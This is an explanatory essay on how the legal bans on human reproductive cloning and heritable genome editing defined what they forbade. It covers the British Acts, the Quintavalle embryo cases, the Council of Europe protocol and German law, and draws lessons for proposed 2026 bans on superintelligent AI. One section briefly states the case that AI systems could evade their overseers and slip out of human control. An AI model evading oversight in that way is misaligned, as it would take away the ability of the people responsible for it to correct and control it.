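# Defining a Prohibited Capability: What the Bans on Human Cloning and Heritable Genome Editing Teach About Banning AI Above a Threshold

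## What was banned, and what a legal prohibition has to specify

Human reproductive cloning and heritable genome editing are among the few technologies that legislatures outlawed before anyone could use them. Reproductive cloning means making an embryo that copies one individual's nuclear genome and bringing it to birth. Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of embryos, eggs, sperm or their precursor cells and then using them to start a pregnancy. Britain passed a ban on one form of cloning in 1990, six years before the birth of the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. A European treaty of 1997 ruled out deliberate changes to the DNA of descendants, two decades before anyone reported an edited child. In September 2026 lawmakers in Washington and London proposed similar bans on artificial superintelligence, which roughly means AI that exceeds human cognitive ability across most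 domains, though the bills define it differently. Drafters of such a law have to describe something that does not exist yet, using words that a court can apply once it does.

A ban is easy to adopt when nobody can yet do what it prohibits. Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor, wrote in Stanford Law School's *Of Science, CRISPR-Cas9, and Asilomar* that forswearing germline modification had been "an easy promise to make when it was impossible". He thought a similar promise about cloned babies, around 2000, had made it easier for laboratory cloning to go ahead. But such a ban also goes untested, because people have little reason to look for gaps in its wording until the technique exists.

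### Copying an embryo

A human cell keeps nearly all of its DNA in the nucleus. The rest is in the mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy. In nuclear transfer, as the National Research Council's *Scientific and Medical Aspects of Human Reproductive Cloning* (2002) explains, a scientist removes the chromosomes from an egg and replaces them with the nucleus of a body cell from the individual to be copied. According to the National Human Genome Research Institute's *Cloning Fact Sheet*, the scientist can either inject the nucleus with a needle or use an electric current to fuse the whole body cell with the emptied egg. The scientist then stimulates the egg. If it divides, it becomes a blastocyst, a ball of roughly a hundred cells, within about five days.

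Up to this point, nobody could tell from the embryo whether it is meant for reproduction or research. If a doctor transfers it to a uterus and a birth follows, that is reproductive cloning. If a scientist destroys it in the laboratory to extract stem cells, that is research cloning. Both are difficult. Dolly the sheep was the only live birth from 277 cloned embryos, and Greely dates the first successful research cloning with human cells to 2013.

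The copy is also less exact than the word "clone" suggests. Its mitochondrial DNA comes from the egg, so it matches the original completely only if the egg came from the nucleus donor herself or from the donor's mother. A law that forbids creating "identical" people therefore has to specify whether their mitochondrial DNA must match as well as their nuclear DNA.

Embryo splitting is simpler and much closer to nature. A sperm fertilises an egg in a dish, the embryo divides into two and then four cells, and a scientist separates them so that each can develop alone. The National Research Council says the limit is probably four identical humans, because the cells soon lose the ability to form a whole embryo. The children would be twins, triplets or quadruplets with two genetic parents, and none would be a copy of anyone already alive.

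Parthenogenesis is development from an unfertilised egg. Some animals reproduce this way, but mammals do not. Scientists can make a mammalian egg divide without sperm by imitating the wave of calcium that a sperm normally triggers, according to *Biomechanical Signaling in Oocytes and Parthenogenetic Cells*, but the embryos stop growing before term. A functional placenta needs certain genes that work only in the copy inherited from the father. This barrier may be easier to overcome than it seems. A 2025 review, *Epigenetics, human imprintome, and chronic diseases*, reports that in mice only two stretches of paternally marked DNA account for it.

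### Editing a genome

Cloning copies a genome, whereas editing alters one. In the best-known editing method, CRISPR-Cas9, researchers make a short piece of RNA that matches a chosen stretch of DNA. The RNA guides an enzyme, Cas9, to that spot, where the enzyme cuts the DNA. MedlinePlus' *What are genome editing and CRISPR-Cas9?* explains that researchers then use the cell's own repair machinery to delete, add or replace genetic material.

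The law treats gene editing differently depending on which cells are edited. Changes to body cells, such as blood or liver cells, are not inherited, but changes to the germline, meaning eggs, sperm, their precursor cells and early embryos, can pass to descendants. *Heritable polygenic editing* notes that British and American regulators have approved a CRISPR therapy for body cells. The American Society of Human Genetics (ASHG) lists embryo editing in its *Gene Editing Fact Sheet* (2025) under the heading "banned in many countries".

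Mitochondrial replacement is hard to classify as either cloning or editing. A woman whose mitochondria carry a disease supplies the nuclear DNA, a donor supplies an egg with healthy mitochondria, and doctors combine the two. In *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020), the US National Academy of Medicine, the National Academy of Sciences and the Royal Society point out that the procedure moves whole sets of chromosomes from one egg to another without changing any DNA sequence. But the child's mitochondrial DNA comes from the donor, and a daughter can pass it on. Whether this counts as modifying the genome depends on how the rule is worded.

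### From 1990 to 2026

- 1990: The UK Parliament's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* puts the creation and use of embryos outside the body under licence, and rules out any licence for one cloning technique.
- February 1997: Scottish researchers' success in cloning Dolly from an adult cell becomes public. She was born the year before.
- 1997: The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, adopts the Oviedo Convention on biomedicine. Article 13 forbids interventions that aim to change the genome of descendants. According to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, the convention binds 30 states.
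- January 1998: The convention gains a protocol against cloning, the Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (1998).
- December 2001: The UK Parliament's *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001* becomes law, nineteen days after a High Court judge held that the 1990 Act did not govern embryos made by nuclear transfer.
- 2018: He Jiankui, a scientist working in Shenzhen, announces the birth of twin girls from embryos that he had edited.
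- September 2026: Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announce a US bill on the 3rd, in the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Five days later the Labour MP Alex Sobel brings a bill to the UK Parliament. The campaign group ControlAI drew it up, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports.

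### The parts of a prohibition

In its guidance *Introducing or amending criminal offences or penalties*, the UK government asks officials to be clear about which behaviour they mean to criminalise, which they do not, and what state of mind the offence requires. A fuller list of what a ban should specify has seven parts: the object banned, the trigger act, the mental element, the exceptions, the territorial reach, the sanction and a way to amend the ban. The 2001 Act is short enough that a reader can quickly find most of these parts and see which ones its drafters left out.

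The Act's object is "a human embryo which has been created otherwise than by fertilisation". Its trigger act, the human act that constitutes the offence, is placing that embryo in a woman. Creating the embryo is not an offence under the Act. If Parliament had kept the same object but made creation the trigger, the Act would have banned research cloning as well.

The Act contains no mental element. Drafters usually choose among intention, recklessness (taking a risk one knows to be unjustified) and strict liability, under which the prosecution need not prove fault. The Australian Attorney-General's Department's *5.1 Fault elements* describes strict liability offences as usually specialised, with minor penalties. When a British statute creates a serious offence and is silent on fault, courts normally presume that Parliament meant to require it. Chinese authorities found that the team behind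 the 2018 births had "misled doctors into unknowingly implanting gene-edited embryos", as the three academies recount. Those doctors performed the act that many laws would treat as triggering the offence. They would be guilty under strict liability but not under an offence that requires knowledge, in which case the prosecutor would need another way to convict the person who deceived them.

The 2001 Act has no exceptions either. The 1990 Act, by contrast, relies on exceptions, in the form of licences. Nobody may create, keep or use an embryo without a licence, and the Act includes a short list of things that no licence can authorise.

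The 2001 Act applies within the United Kingdom, and the government may extend it to the Channel Islands by order. It does not cover a British doctor who performs the prohibited act abroad. The maximum sentence is ten years' imprisonment, a fine or both. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the Director of Public Prosecutions must consent before a case can start.

The 2001 Act gave ministers no power to adjust the ban itself, so changing it took another statute. In 2008 the UK Parliament replaced the ban with a permitted-list definition, which bans everything except what it describes as allowed, and let ministers add embryos treated to prevent serious mitochondrial disease to the list. Australia's *Prohibition of Human Cloning Act 2002* lets ministers widen its ban through regulations that declare further things to be a "chimeric embryo", a human embryo with animal cells or parts of cells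 in it. The Oviedo Convention relies on periodic review instead, and one such review produced the Council of Europe's *Conclusions of the re-examination process of Article 13*.

### Four ways to define the object

A definition by method prohibits a named technique, such as putting the nucleus of a body cell into an egg whose own nucleus has been removed. Such a rule is easy to apply, because laboratory records show whether the step took place, but newer techniques can fall outside its wording. The 1990 Act barred any licence for "replacing a nucleus of a cell of an embryo". The scientists who made Dolly instead replaced the nucleus of an egg, which that wording did not cover.

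Under a definition by result, no one may bring about the birth of a person with the same nuclear genes as another. The National Research Council favoured this understanding of cloning because it would also cover techniques not yet invented, if they yielded genetically identical individuals.

A definition by act names a step that somebody takes. The 2001 bill, for example, banned placing in a woman an embryo that did not come from fertilisation. Hazel Blears, the health minister who took the bill through the Commons, told MPs that it deliberately avoided prescribing techniques so that it would cover even those that seemed "unachievable or impossible" at the time (Hansard).

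A definition by purpose prohibits an act only when it is done for a particular aim, such as making a cloned embryo in order to produce a child. This does not restrict research, but the prosecutor must prove what someone intended, and intentions can change while an embryo is frozen.

Real provisions mix these. The Council of Europe's protocol prohibits interventions "seeking to create a human being genetically identical to another", which joins a purpose to a result. Without the word "seeking", prosecutors might have to wait for a birth, and the ban might cover a fertility doctor whose hormone treatment happened to produce twins. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Additional Protocol* (1998) states explicitly that the protocol is not concerned with such treatment.

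Every definition is over-inclusive, catching things its makers did not mean to catch, or under-inclusive, missing things they did, and often it is both. A ban on nuclear transfer itself would stop research cloning as well as cloned babies, because both begin with it. The National Research Council noted that this shared first step had led Congress to consider bills covering parts of stem cell research. The 2001 Act appears not to cover embryo splitting, since a split embryo began with fertilisation, but the protocol does. The Act also catches parthenogenesis, although a parthenogenetic embryo carries a reshuffled selection of its mother's genes and is not an exact copy of her. During the debate, the MPs Simon Thomas and Andrew Lansley raised another gap by asking about a cloned embryo implanted in an animal or grown in an artificial womb, and Blears conceded that such cases might need later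 legislation.

Bio-IT World's *How the World's Governments Have Regulated Human Genome Editing* (2016) summarises a survey of national laws by Rosario Isasi, Erika Kleiderman and Bartha Maria Knoppers of McGill University. They found that blanket bans could prove unenforceable or deter useful medicine, while laws with exceptions for accepted medical practice could become insignificant as that practice changed.

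### What an AI model is, and what it can do

The systems that the 2026 bills address are built by a process called training. A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers called weights. These start out random. Developers feed the model text, and it predicts the next word fragment. An algorithm measures the error and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After trillions of fragments, the predictions are good, and the weights encode grammar, facts and a fair amount of problem-solving ability. Further training rewards answers that people rate highly or that pass an automated check, such as code that runs.

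Developers choose a model's data, size and amount of computing, but they don't write its abilities in by hand, so they have to test it afterwards to find out what it can do. A capability is a kind of task that a system can perform under given conditions, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software. A model that fails a task on one attempt may manage it with more time to reason, access to tools, or a little extra training, so a failed test is weak evidence that the capability is missing. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a rule begins to apply. A developer may pass it some time before running the test that reveals this, whereas a doctor who places an embryo in a woman knows when she does it.

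The main argument for a ban is that humans could lose control of AI. Sanders and Casar speak of machines that humans cannot control, and Axios adds in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) that the companies themselves admit they may be unable to control the models they release. ControlAI warns of human extinction. On this view, rules about use come too late if a system can evade its overseers, so the only safe time to intervene is before anyone builds it.

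The British government will not support Sobel's bill, though it is exploring narrower measures on national security, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). Replying to a January 2026 Lords debate on an international moratorium, the minister Baroness Lloyd stressed what advanced AI could do for science, public services and growth (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). In an answer that Westminster Brief reproduces, the government also said that the definition of superintelligence, and whether it is achievable at all, are still debated. The point about benefits bears on whether a ban is wise. The point about definition is a weaker objection to banning as such, because Parliament outlawed cloning while the courts were still deciding what "embryo" meant.

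## Defining cloning by its method: the British embryo cases

The dispute over the word "embryo" arose from two clauses in the 1990 Act. Section 1(1) set the scope of the Act's licensing system by defining an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete", and it also included an egg in the process of fertilisation. The Act set up a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), to issue licences, and section 3(3)(d) limited what it could license. As first passed, that section ruled out "replacing a nucleus of a cell of an embryo" with one from a person, an embryo or a later stage of an embryo's development.

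This clause (the "nucleus clause") did not cover the technique that produced Dolly, which replaces the nucleus of an unfertilised egg, because such an egg is neither an embryo nor a cell of one. Read literally, the definition did not cover the technique either, because nuclear transfer involves no sperm and so fertilisation is never complete.

Losing the definition was much more serious than losing the nucleus clause. Without the clause, the HFEA could still refuse a licence to anyone who wanted to clone a baby, and it had said it would. The British ban rested on that refusal until the court case, as Hazel Blears told MPs in Hansard's *Human Reproductive Cloning Bill [Lords]*, from the official record of debates. But a regulator can refuse a licence only for something that requires one. If a cloned embryo was not an "embryo", a scientist could make it, experiment on it or put it in a woman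 without asking the HFEA.

In 1997 counsel advised the government that a court would look to the Act's purpose and apply it to cloned embryos, and ministers relied on that advice. In December 2000 the minister Yvette Cooper assured the Commons that human reproductive cloning "is illegal; it will stay illegal". A month later two senior lawyers in the House of Lords, Lord Rawlinson and Lord Brennan, warned that the courts might disagree. Hansard shows that the MP Oliver Heald cited their warning against the government in November 2001.

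### The ProLife Alliance goes to court

The ProLife Alliance, an anti-abortion pressure group led by Bruno Quintavalle, began its challenge in the summer of 2001. It opposed all human cloning, yet it asked a judge to declare that cloned embryos were free of legal control. BioNews, a British newsletter on fertility and genetics, explained the tactic: if the group won, ministers would need a new Act of Parliament to regulate the creation of cloned embryos. As a fallback, the group argued that if the 1990 Act did cover cloned embryos, then the nucleus clause must cover them too, and the HFEA could not license them even for research.

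On 15 November 2001 Mr Justice Crane accepted the main argument. He held in *Regina (on the Application of Bruno Quintavalle on Behalf of Pro-Life Alliance)* (2001) that the Act required fertilisation, which a product of nuclear transfer had not undergone. He agreed that people would naturally call it an embryo, at least once it had two cells. It was therefore an embryo in ordinary speech and in biology but not under the Act. He chose this literal reading even though he thought the government had a powerful case for a purposive interpretation, which means reading a statute in light of what the legislature was trying to achieve.

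After the court's ruling, almost nothing could stop scientists in Britain from legally cloning a human baby. The Independent's *Cloning of babies can go ahead, court rules* reported that nothing could, but in the Lords debate eleven days later (Hansard, 2001), Baroness Walmsley pointed out that a cloner would need donated eggs, and that storing them without a licence, or breaking the terms of one, was still unlawful. Lord Winston, a fertility specialist, added that British collaborators would lose their licences.

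The government did not want to depend on such obstacles. Severino Antinori, an Italian doctor who had announced plans to clone babies, was said to want a programme in Britain, and on 25 November an American company announced that it had made cloned human embryos. According to the explanatory notes to the UK Parliament's 2001 Act, peers received the bill on 21 November and put it through all its remaining stages on the 26th, MPs dealt with it in a single day on the 29th, and it became law on 4 December. Nobody in either debate defended reproductive cloning, but many objected to the haste, and the MP John Redwood asked whether it would not be better "to go to sea in a boat than in a sieve".

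### "Created otherwise than by fertilisation"

The new Act banned placing in a woman any human embryo "created otherwise than by fertilisation", and named no technique. Blears told MPs that a list of techniques would be out of date within months. Lord Hunt, the health minister who took the bill through the Lords, said that how an embryo was created would settle every case. The 1990 Act governed embryos created by fertilisation, for which a clinic needed a licence, and nobody could place any other embryo in a woman.

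This definition still relies on method, but it names the one method allowed and bans all others, including any not yet invented. Its reliability therefore depends on the word "fertilisation", which the bill left undefined. Lord Brennan, who supported the ban, proposed defining it as the fertilisation of a human egg by a single human sperm. Hansard (2001) records Lord Winston's objection that two sperm sometimes enter one egg, in nature as well as in the clinic. He added that biologists disagreed about when fertilisation happens. Some date it from the sperm's passage through the outer coat of the egg, some from the formation of a nucleus inside it, and others from the first cell division.

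Brennan worried that a jury might ask the judge what "fertilisation" means before deciding whether to convict someone of a serious crime. The judge could not reply that it is an interesting scientific question, or send the jury to the 1990 Act, because the bill did not refer to it. Lord Hunt answered that a more precise definition tends to exclude more, and that two differing definitions might leave some embryos outside both Acts. Both feared acquittals, Brennan because of a vague word and Hunt because of an exact one. Hunt's fear was better founded in 2001, given how the nucleus clause had failed. Vagueness about the moment of fertilisation also hardly matters for a cloned embryo, since no sperm is involved.

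The new wording clearly covered parthenogenesis, and both ministers understood the bill that way. Lord Walton had tabled a narrower amendment that described the embryo as a "female gamete modified by nuclear transplantation", but he gave it up partly because it would have left parthenogenesis legal. Winston mentioned in passing that some people regard parthenogenesis as a form of fertilisation, which a defence lawyer might have argued.

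The 2001 Act did not cover embryo splitting, because a split embryo begins with fertilisation. Lord Hunt relied instead on licensing under the 1990 Act, which still governed these embryos. The HFEA had said that it would not license splitting for treatment. That policy was a real barrier, but the HFEA could drop it without a vote in Parliament. The ban on cloning by nuclear transfer had rested on the same kind of policy until Crane's judgment.

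The MP Evan Harris raised a harder case, in which a scientist takes a cell descended from an ordinary fertilised embryo and returns it to an embryonic state. It is unclear whether fertilisation or the scientist created the result. Blears said she was not entirely sure what kind of cell he meant, and promised him an answer before the end of the day. Every cell in a human body descends from a fertilised egg, so any test based on origin works only if a court can say at what point a new embryo begins.

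### Making a clone without implanting it

Peers and MPs were most troubled that the bill did not restrict laboratory work. Someone could make a cloned embryo, keep it and export it, and commit no offence until a doctor placed it in a woman in the United Kingdom. Lynne Jones, a Labour MP, called this "the big loophole". She argued that cloning a person begins before implantation, and that scientists were free to practise every step up to that point. Blears accepted that nothing would stop someone from making a cloned embryo in Britain and sending it abroad for use in a patient, though she knew of nobody who wanted to. Baroness Walmsley said the 1990 Act protected a fertilised embryo against four things: implantation in a woman outside the licensing rules, implantation in an animal, export, and experiments after fourteen days. The bill protected a cloned embryo only against being placed in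 a woman.

Lord Brennan explained why the ordinary criminal law would not fill the gap. A person is guilty of attempting a crime only after going beyond mere preparation. Getting the patient ready in the treatment room would probably be enough, but making the embryo weeks earlier would not. Lord Hunt replied that people who knowingly helped with an implantation could be guilty of aiding and abetting, or of conspiracy. Those offences would cover a laboratory working with a British clinic, but they were little help with an embryo meant for a clinic overseas, or with one whose maker had not yet decided what to do with it.

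Brennan's own solution was an amendment that would have treated anyone who made or kept such an embryo without an HFEA licence as intending to commit the offence. Crane had just held that the HFEA had no power over cloned embryos, so for the time being it could not have licensed researchers to make them. Despite its exception for licensed work, the amendment would therefore have stopped all research cloning. The government did not want that, and Brennan withdrew the amendment.

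Several MPs asked why ministers did not amend the 1990 Act instead. Andrew Lansley suggested adding cloned embryos to its list of things that nobody may place in a woman, and David Cameron, then a new backbencher, asked much the same. Jones reminded the House that its Science and Technology Committee had recommended a new definition of "embryo", to include any manipulation of cells that produces an organism potentially capable of growing into a human. Blears said that this might require extensive legislation and that the bill was an emergency measure. Changing the definition would have covered the creation of cloned embryos, their export and their implantation in animals all at once, because all the Act's rules depended on the word "embryo". Seven years later Parliament did roughly what the backbenchers had asked.

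### The appeals

The Court of Appeal closed the gap sooner than critics of the gap had expected. On 18 January 2002, about nine weeks after Crane's ruling, the court reversed him in *Regina (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health* (2002). It accepted that judges may adopt a "strained" reading of a statute if the words can bear that reading and it is plainly necessary to carry out Parliament's intention. Here, Parliament had thought it essential, on ethical grounds, to strictly control the creation and use of embryos. Cloned embryos therefore fell within the Act, and making one without a licence was again a crime.

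The ProLife Alliance appealed to the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. Five judges heard the case in February 2003 and gave judgment on 13 March, according to ICLR's *Regina (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health* (2003). They ruled unanimously for the government. Lord Bingham gave the leading speech, and *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle* (2003), a summary with long extracts, preserves much of his reasoning. The following step-by-step account of the argument also draws on a BioNews commentary by Emily Jackson, a lecturer in law and a member of the HFEA.

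1. A court must give effect to Parliament's purpose. It should read a disputed phrase in the context of the whole Act, and read the Act in the light of the situation that led to it.
2. Words keep the meaning they had when Parliament used them, but they can apply to things that did not exist then. Bingham's example was a judge who had held that a tape recording is a "document", because one of the main functions of a document is to provide information.
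3. In 1990 Parliament did not know that anyone could make a live human embryo without fertilisation. It cannot have written "where fertilisation is complete" in order to separate embryos made by fertilisation from embryos made in some other way.
4. The phrase must therefore have had a different job, which was to fix the time at which the Act's protection starts.
5. The Act's purpose was to protect live human embryos outside the body. An embryo made by nuclear transfer is one of these, so the Act governs it.

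Jackson adds that the drafter must have taken the ordinary meaning of "embryo" for granted, because the Act defined the word as "a live human embryo", using it in its own definition. On this view, "live" and "human" specify which embryos the Act covers, and the phrase about fertilisation is not part of the definition. That is why the Lords, unlike the Court of Appeal, did not think they were straining the language.

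By contrast, the Lords read the nucleus clause literally, as covering the replacement of a nucleus in an embryo but not in an egg. Cloned embryos therefore needed a licence, which the HFEA could grant for research. This had been the government's position before the case began.

### Where the reasoning is open to attack

Quintavalle disputed Bingham's claim that Parliament did not know an embryo could come about with no fertilisation at any stage. In BioNews' *Shoddy judgement from Law Lords* he wrote that cloning by nuclear replacement appeared in the 1984 Warnock report, on which Parliament based the Act, as well as in the white paper and the debates. Parliament must have known of it, he argued, or it would not have written the nucleus clause. This is a good point, but the clause shows only that Parliament had heard of moving nuclei. It refers to the nucleus "of a cell of an embryo", and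 so assumes that an embryo already exists, presumably from fertilisation. That wording is consistent with Bingham's claim. If the white paper or the debates did discuss transfer into an unfertilised egg as a practical prospect, the third step in the argument is weakened.

*Applying Laws Across Time*, an academic study of how courts apply old statutes to new facts, argues that cloned embryos clearly fell outside the phrase "where fertilisation is complete". It says the phrase had not changed its meaning since 1990 and that no reading, however strained, could include them. On this account, the appeal judges would not accept the alternative, which would have let anyone make a cloned embryo for any purpose and put it in an animal or a woman. The tape recording is a weak parallel, because "document" is a general word that can cover a new kind of record, while "where fertilisation is complete"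 describes an event that does not happen in a cloned embryo. The Lords' answer therefore depends on reading the phrase as concerning only timing. That reading is possible but hardly the obvious one, and a High Court judge who knew the arguments for it had rejected it.

Another complaint is that the Lords read one clause according to its purpose and the other literally. If Parliament's aim was to stop cloning, as Quintavalle insisted, a purposive reading of the nucleus clause should have banned nuclear transfer into eggs as well. BioNews conceded that the approach looked contradictory but defended the outcome. Parliament certainly wanted no cloned babies, but it had allowed scientists to create embryos for research and in 2001 had widened the purposes of that research, so it would probably have accepted cloned embryos in the laboratory. This is a plausible account of what Parliament wanted,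 but it is an awkward legal argument because it depends partly on what a later Parliament did and because, as Jackson notes, judges are not supposed to ask what Parliament would have wanted had it foreseen a new technique.

The most important difficulty for a prohibition is that the 1990 Act was partly a criminal statute, under which creating an embryo without a licence was an offence. Lord Brennan had explained the usual rule during the debates on the 2001 bill: a criminal court reads a statute strictly and resolves doubts in favour of the accused. "The critical test is what it says, not what you think it says," he told the minister. The rule exists for fairness, because people should be able to tell from the words of a law whether they are about to break it. Under Crane's reading, a scientist who made a cloned embryo was not breaking the law. But English courts treat their rulings as stating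 what the law has been all along, so a scientist who relied on Crane and made a cloned embryo in December 2001 would, in theory, have committed a crime.

No such scientist came forward, and nobody was on trial. The case was a judicial review, in which a court decides whether a public body has understood its powers correctly, and that made a broad reading easier to accept. The Lords drew on a 1981 case about whether nurses could lawfully carry out an abortion procedure that was unknown when Parliament passed the Abortion Act. A generous reading protected the nurses from prosecution in that case, but it enlarged a crime in Quintavalle's. If the question had first come up at the trial of a scientist who faced prison, the judges would have been far more inclined to apply the strict rule, and the definition might well have failed permanently. Purposive interpretation did save the 1990 Act, but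 the outcome was uncertain for sixteen months, and the case was heard in the type of proceedings most favourable to a broad reading.

The rescue also settled the meaning of only one word. In 2001 Baroness Knight had warned peers about embryos made by fusing a human cell with an animal's egg, since no court had decided whether these were human. In November 2006 researchers at King's College London and Newcastle University applied to the HFEA for licences to make something very similar, cytoplasmic hybrid embryos, which combine human nuclear DNA with an animal's egg. The Science and Technology Committee's *Select Committee on Science and Technology Fifth Report* recounts that the HFEA had already had to take legal advice on whether such embryos counted as "human" under the Act. Jackson had predicted something like this in 2003, when she wrote that the Act's words might in time "become strained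 beyond breaking point" and that Parliament would have to revise the whole Act.

### The permitted list of 2008

Parliament did so in the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008*, which amended the 1990 Act to remove the nucleus clause and take fertilisation out of the basic definition of an embryo. It also repealed the 2001 Act. The 1990 Act now defines "embryo" as a live human embryo, including an egg that is being fertilised or "is undergoing any other process capable of resulting in an embryo". Embryos that mix human and animal material have a separate category. The method of creation therefore no longer decides whether the licensing system applies.

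How an embryo was made still determines whether it may be placed in a patient. The central rule is now that "No person shall place in a woman an embryo other than a permitted embryo". Under the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008*, a permitted embryo must come from the fertilisation of a permitted egg by permitted sperm. The nuclear and mitochondrial DNA of its cells must be unaltered, and it may contain no added cells except those produced by the division of its own cells. Permitted eggs must come from a woman's ovaries and permitted sperm from a man's testes, also with unaltered DNA. The Act defines "woman" and "man" to include girls and boys, but only from birth, so an egg taken from an aborted fetus does not qualify.

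The 2001 Act's only test was whether an embryo came from fertilisation. The permitted list sets conditions on the egg, the sperm and everything that has happened to the embryo since. The comparison below leaves aside what the HFEA may separately refuse to license.

| Placed in a woman | Forbidden by the 2001 Act? | Forbidden by the 2008 list? |
|---|---|---|
| Embryo made by nuclear transfer | Yes | Yes |
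| Embryo made by parthenogenesis | Yes | Yes |
| Half of a split embryo | No | Probably not |
| Embryo with edited DNA | No | Yes |
| Embryo from eggs or sperm grown from stem cells | No | Yes |

The law still does not clearly prohibit embryo splitting. The list forbids adding cells to an embryo but not removing them. It could hardly forbid removal, because clinics remove cells to test embryos for inherited disease. A prosecutor might argue that the separated half did not come from fertilisation, but a court that reads criminal law strictly would probably disagree. The HFEA's licensing policy therefore remains Britain's barrier to making twins on purpose.

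The great advantage of a permitted list is that its drafters do not have to predict new techniques. They describe the familiar process of conception in a dish, and whatever departs from it is unlawful until Parliament decides otherwise. If someone invents a cloning technique next year, prosecutors will ask whether a man's sperm fertilised a woman's egg and whether anyone altered the resulting embryo, rather than whether the technique resembles nuclear transfer. They should be able to answer both questions from the laboratory's records. Courts also have much less need to guess at Parliament's purpose, since Parliament has stated its default for unknown cases.

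Because the list bans anything it does not include, it forbids useful inventions along with dangerous ones. If doctors learn to grow healthy sperm from an infertile man's skin cells, they will not be able to use the sperm to help him have a child, however safe it proves, until Parliament passes another Act. Ministers can extend the list by regulation only for treatments for serious mitochondrial disease. A permitted list suits a field where acceptable practice is narrow, familiar and slow to change, as fertility treatment was in 2008. In a field where practice changes every few months, legislators would have to either amend the list constantly or accept a ban on most new practices.

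A permitted list also depends on a definition, in this case of an embryo. Scientists can now grow stem cells into structures that resemble early embryos, using neither egg nor sperm. Such a structure could not meet the conditions for a permitted embryo. But *Regulating embryo models in the UK* points out that the rule forbids placing in a woman "an embryo" that is not permitted, and that the current assumption is that these models are not embryos under the Act. If so, putting one in a woman would be lawful. The 2001 Act would have had the same gap, since it too applied only to "a human embryo".

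The practical danger is small for now. The same article notes that placing an embryo model in a woman would be unsafe for her and would breach a doctor's professional duties, and that clinicians and scientists agree nobody should attempt it in the foreseeable future. It recommends that any new legislation close the gap by forbidding the procedure. Parliament would then have to define "embryo model" or find a broader term that also covers whatever scientists build later. It could not ban placing "anything" other than a permitted embryo in a woman, because that would also ban contraceptive coils.

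## Defining cloning by its result: genetic identity

The British bans described how an embryo may be created, while other lawmakers described the outcome they wanted to prevent, a person who is a genetic copy of somebody else. Drafters of such a law do not need to know how anyone will make the copy. But a court has to decide whether two genomes are the same, and a cloned genome almost never matches the original exactly.

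The first binding international ban on human cloning, a 1998 Council of Europe protocol, defined cloning by its result. Nineteen European countries signed it on the day it opened for signature, as Laurance reported in The Independent. The protocol prohibits attempts to create a human being "genetically identical" to another, living or dead. The Council of Europe defined two people as genetically identical if they share "the same nuclear gene set".

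The protocol defines genetic identity by nuclear genes because a clone's mitochondrial genes come from the egg donor. If it had required a complete match, almost any cloner could have used the mitochondrial difference as a defence. The Council of Europe's explanatory report notes that only the genes in the nucleus count, so the ban covers nuclear transfer.

According to the explanatory report, the phrase "gene set" is meant to allow for small differences, because cells mutate as a body develops and even natural identical twins may not match in every gene. The report does not specify how much difference is acceptable, and it is not an authoritative interpretation. Nearly all people have the same genes and differ in which versions they carry, so a "gene set" must mean a set of versions. A clone with one version deliberately changed then arguably has a different set. The report does not mention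 deliberate changes.

### How similar is "the same"?

Germany had banned cloning by its result eight years earlier. Section 6 of the Deutscher Bundestag's *Embryonenschutzgesetz*, the Embryo Protection Act of 1990, makes it a crime to artificially bring about a human embryo with "the same genetic information" as another embryo, a foetus, or a living or dead person. After Dolly, parliament asked the federal government whether the Act needed changing. The Bundesregierung's reply, *Bericht zur Frage eines gesetzgeberischen Handlungsbedarfs beim Embryonenschutzgesetz* (1998), frankly describes what can go wrong with an identity test.

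According to the report, legislators in 1990 were mainly thinking of embryo splitting and included the cloning ban as a precaution. But the ban also listed living and dead people, whom splitting cannot copy, so it covered nuclear transfer from an adult more than five years before Dolly's birth. Britain's nucleus clause of the same year did not cover the Dolly technique. This is good evidence that a definition by result can still work when the science moves beyond what its drafters knew.

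The German text, however, does not contain the word "nuclear". In March 1997 the news agency DPA carried Ingo Hansmann's argument that a clone made like Dolly would be outside section 6, because its mitochondrial genes would differ from the original's. The German federal government replied that the Act uses *gleich*, the word for things that match, rather than *derselbe*, the word for one and the same thing; that the section's purpose, as its heading "Cloning" makes clear, is to prevent copies of people; and that the difference is tiny, at 13 genes out of roughly 100,000.

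In 2004 the Nationaler Ethikrat, Germany's national ethics council, counted 37 mitochondrial genes out of about 25,000, or 0.15%, roughly ten times the earlier figure. Counted in letters of DNA, the share is far smaller, about 16,600 out of 3.2 billion. Most legal scholars agreed with the government that such a difference did not matter, but the council described a case in which it would. If the person who supplied the nucleus had a disease caused by faulty mitochondria, a clone made with a healthy donor's egg would not have the disease, even though the two genomes would match almost completely.

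A dispute over the word "embryo" proved more serious than the mitochondrial objection. Under Section 8 of the Act, a fertilised egg capable of development "already" counts as an embryo. The government took "already" to mean that the fertilised egg is the earliest stage the law protects, not the only kind of embryo. Its opponents relied on Article 103(2) of the German constitution, which requires criminal offences to be defined precisely and prevents courts from extending them by analogy. After setting out both views, the council concluded that German law clearly banned embryo splitting but did not clearly ban nuclear transfer. A decade later, according to the Deutscher Ethikrat, the council's successor, German health ministers were still worried that newer methods of reproductive cloning might not be clearly illegal.

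As in Britain, the weak point was the word "embryo", because a definition by result still has to name the thing that must not have it. A German criminal court would have much less freedom to rescue the statute by appealing to its purpose than the British judges had.

### Tracing the chromosomes, or easing the proof

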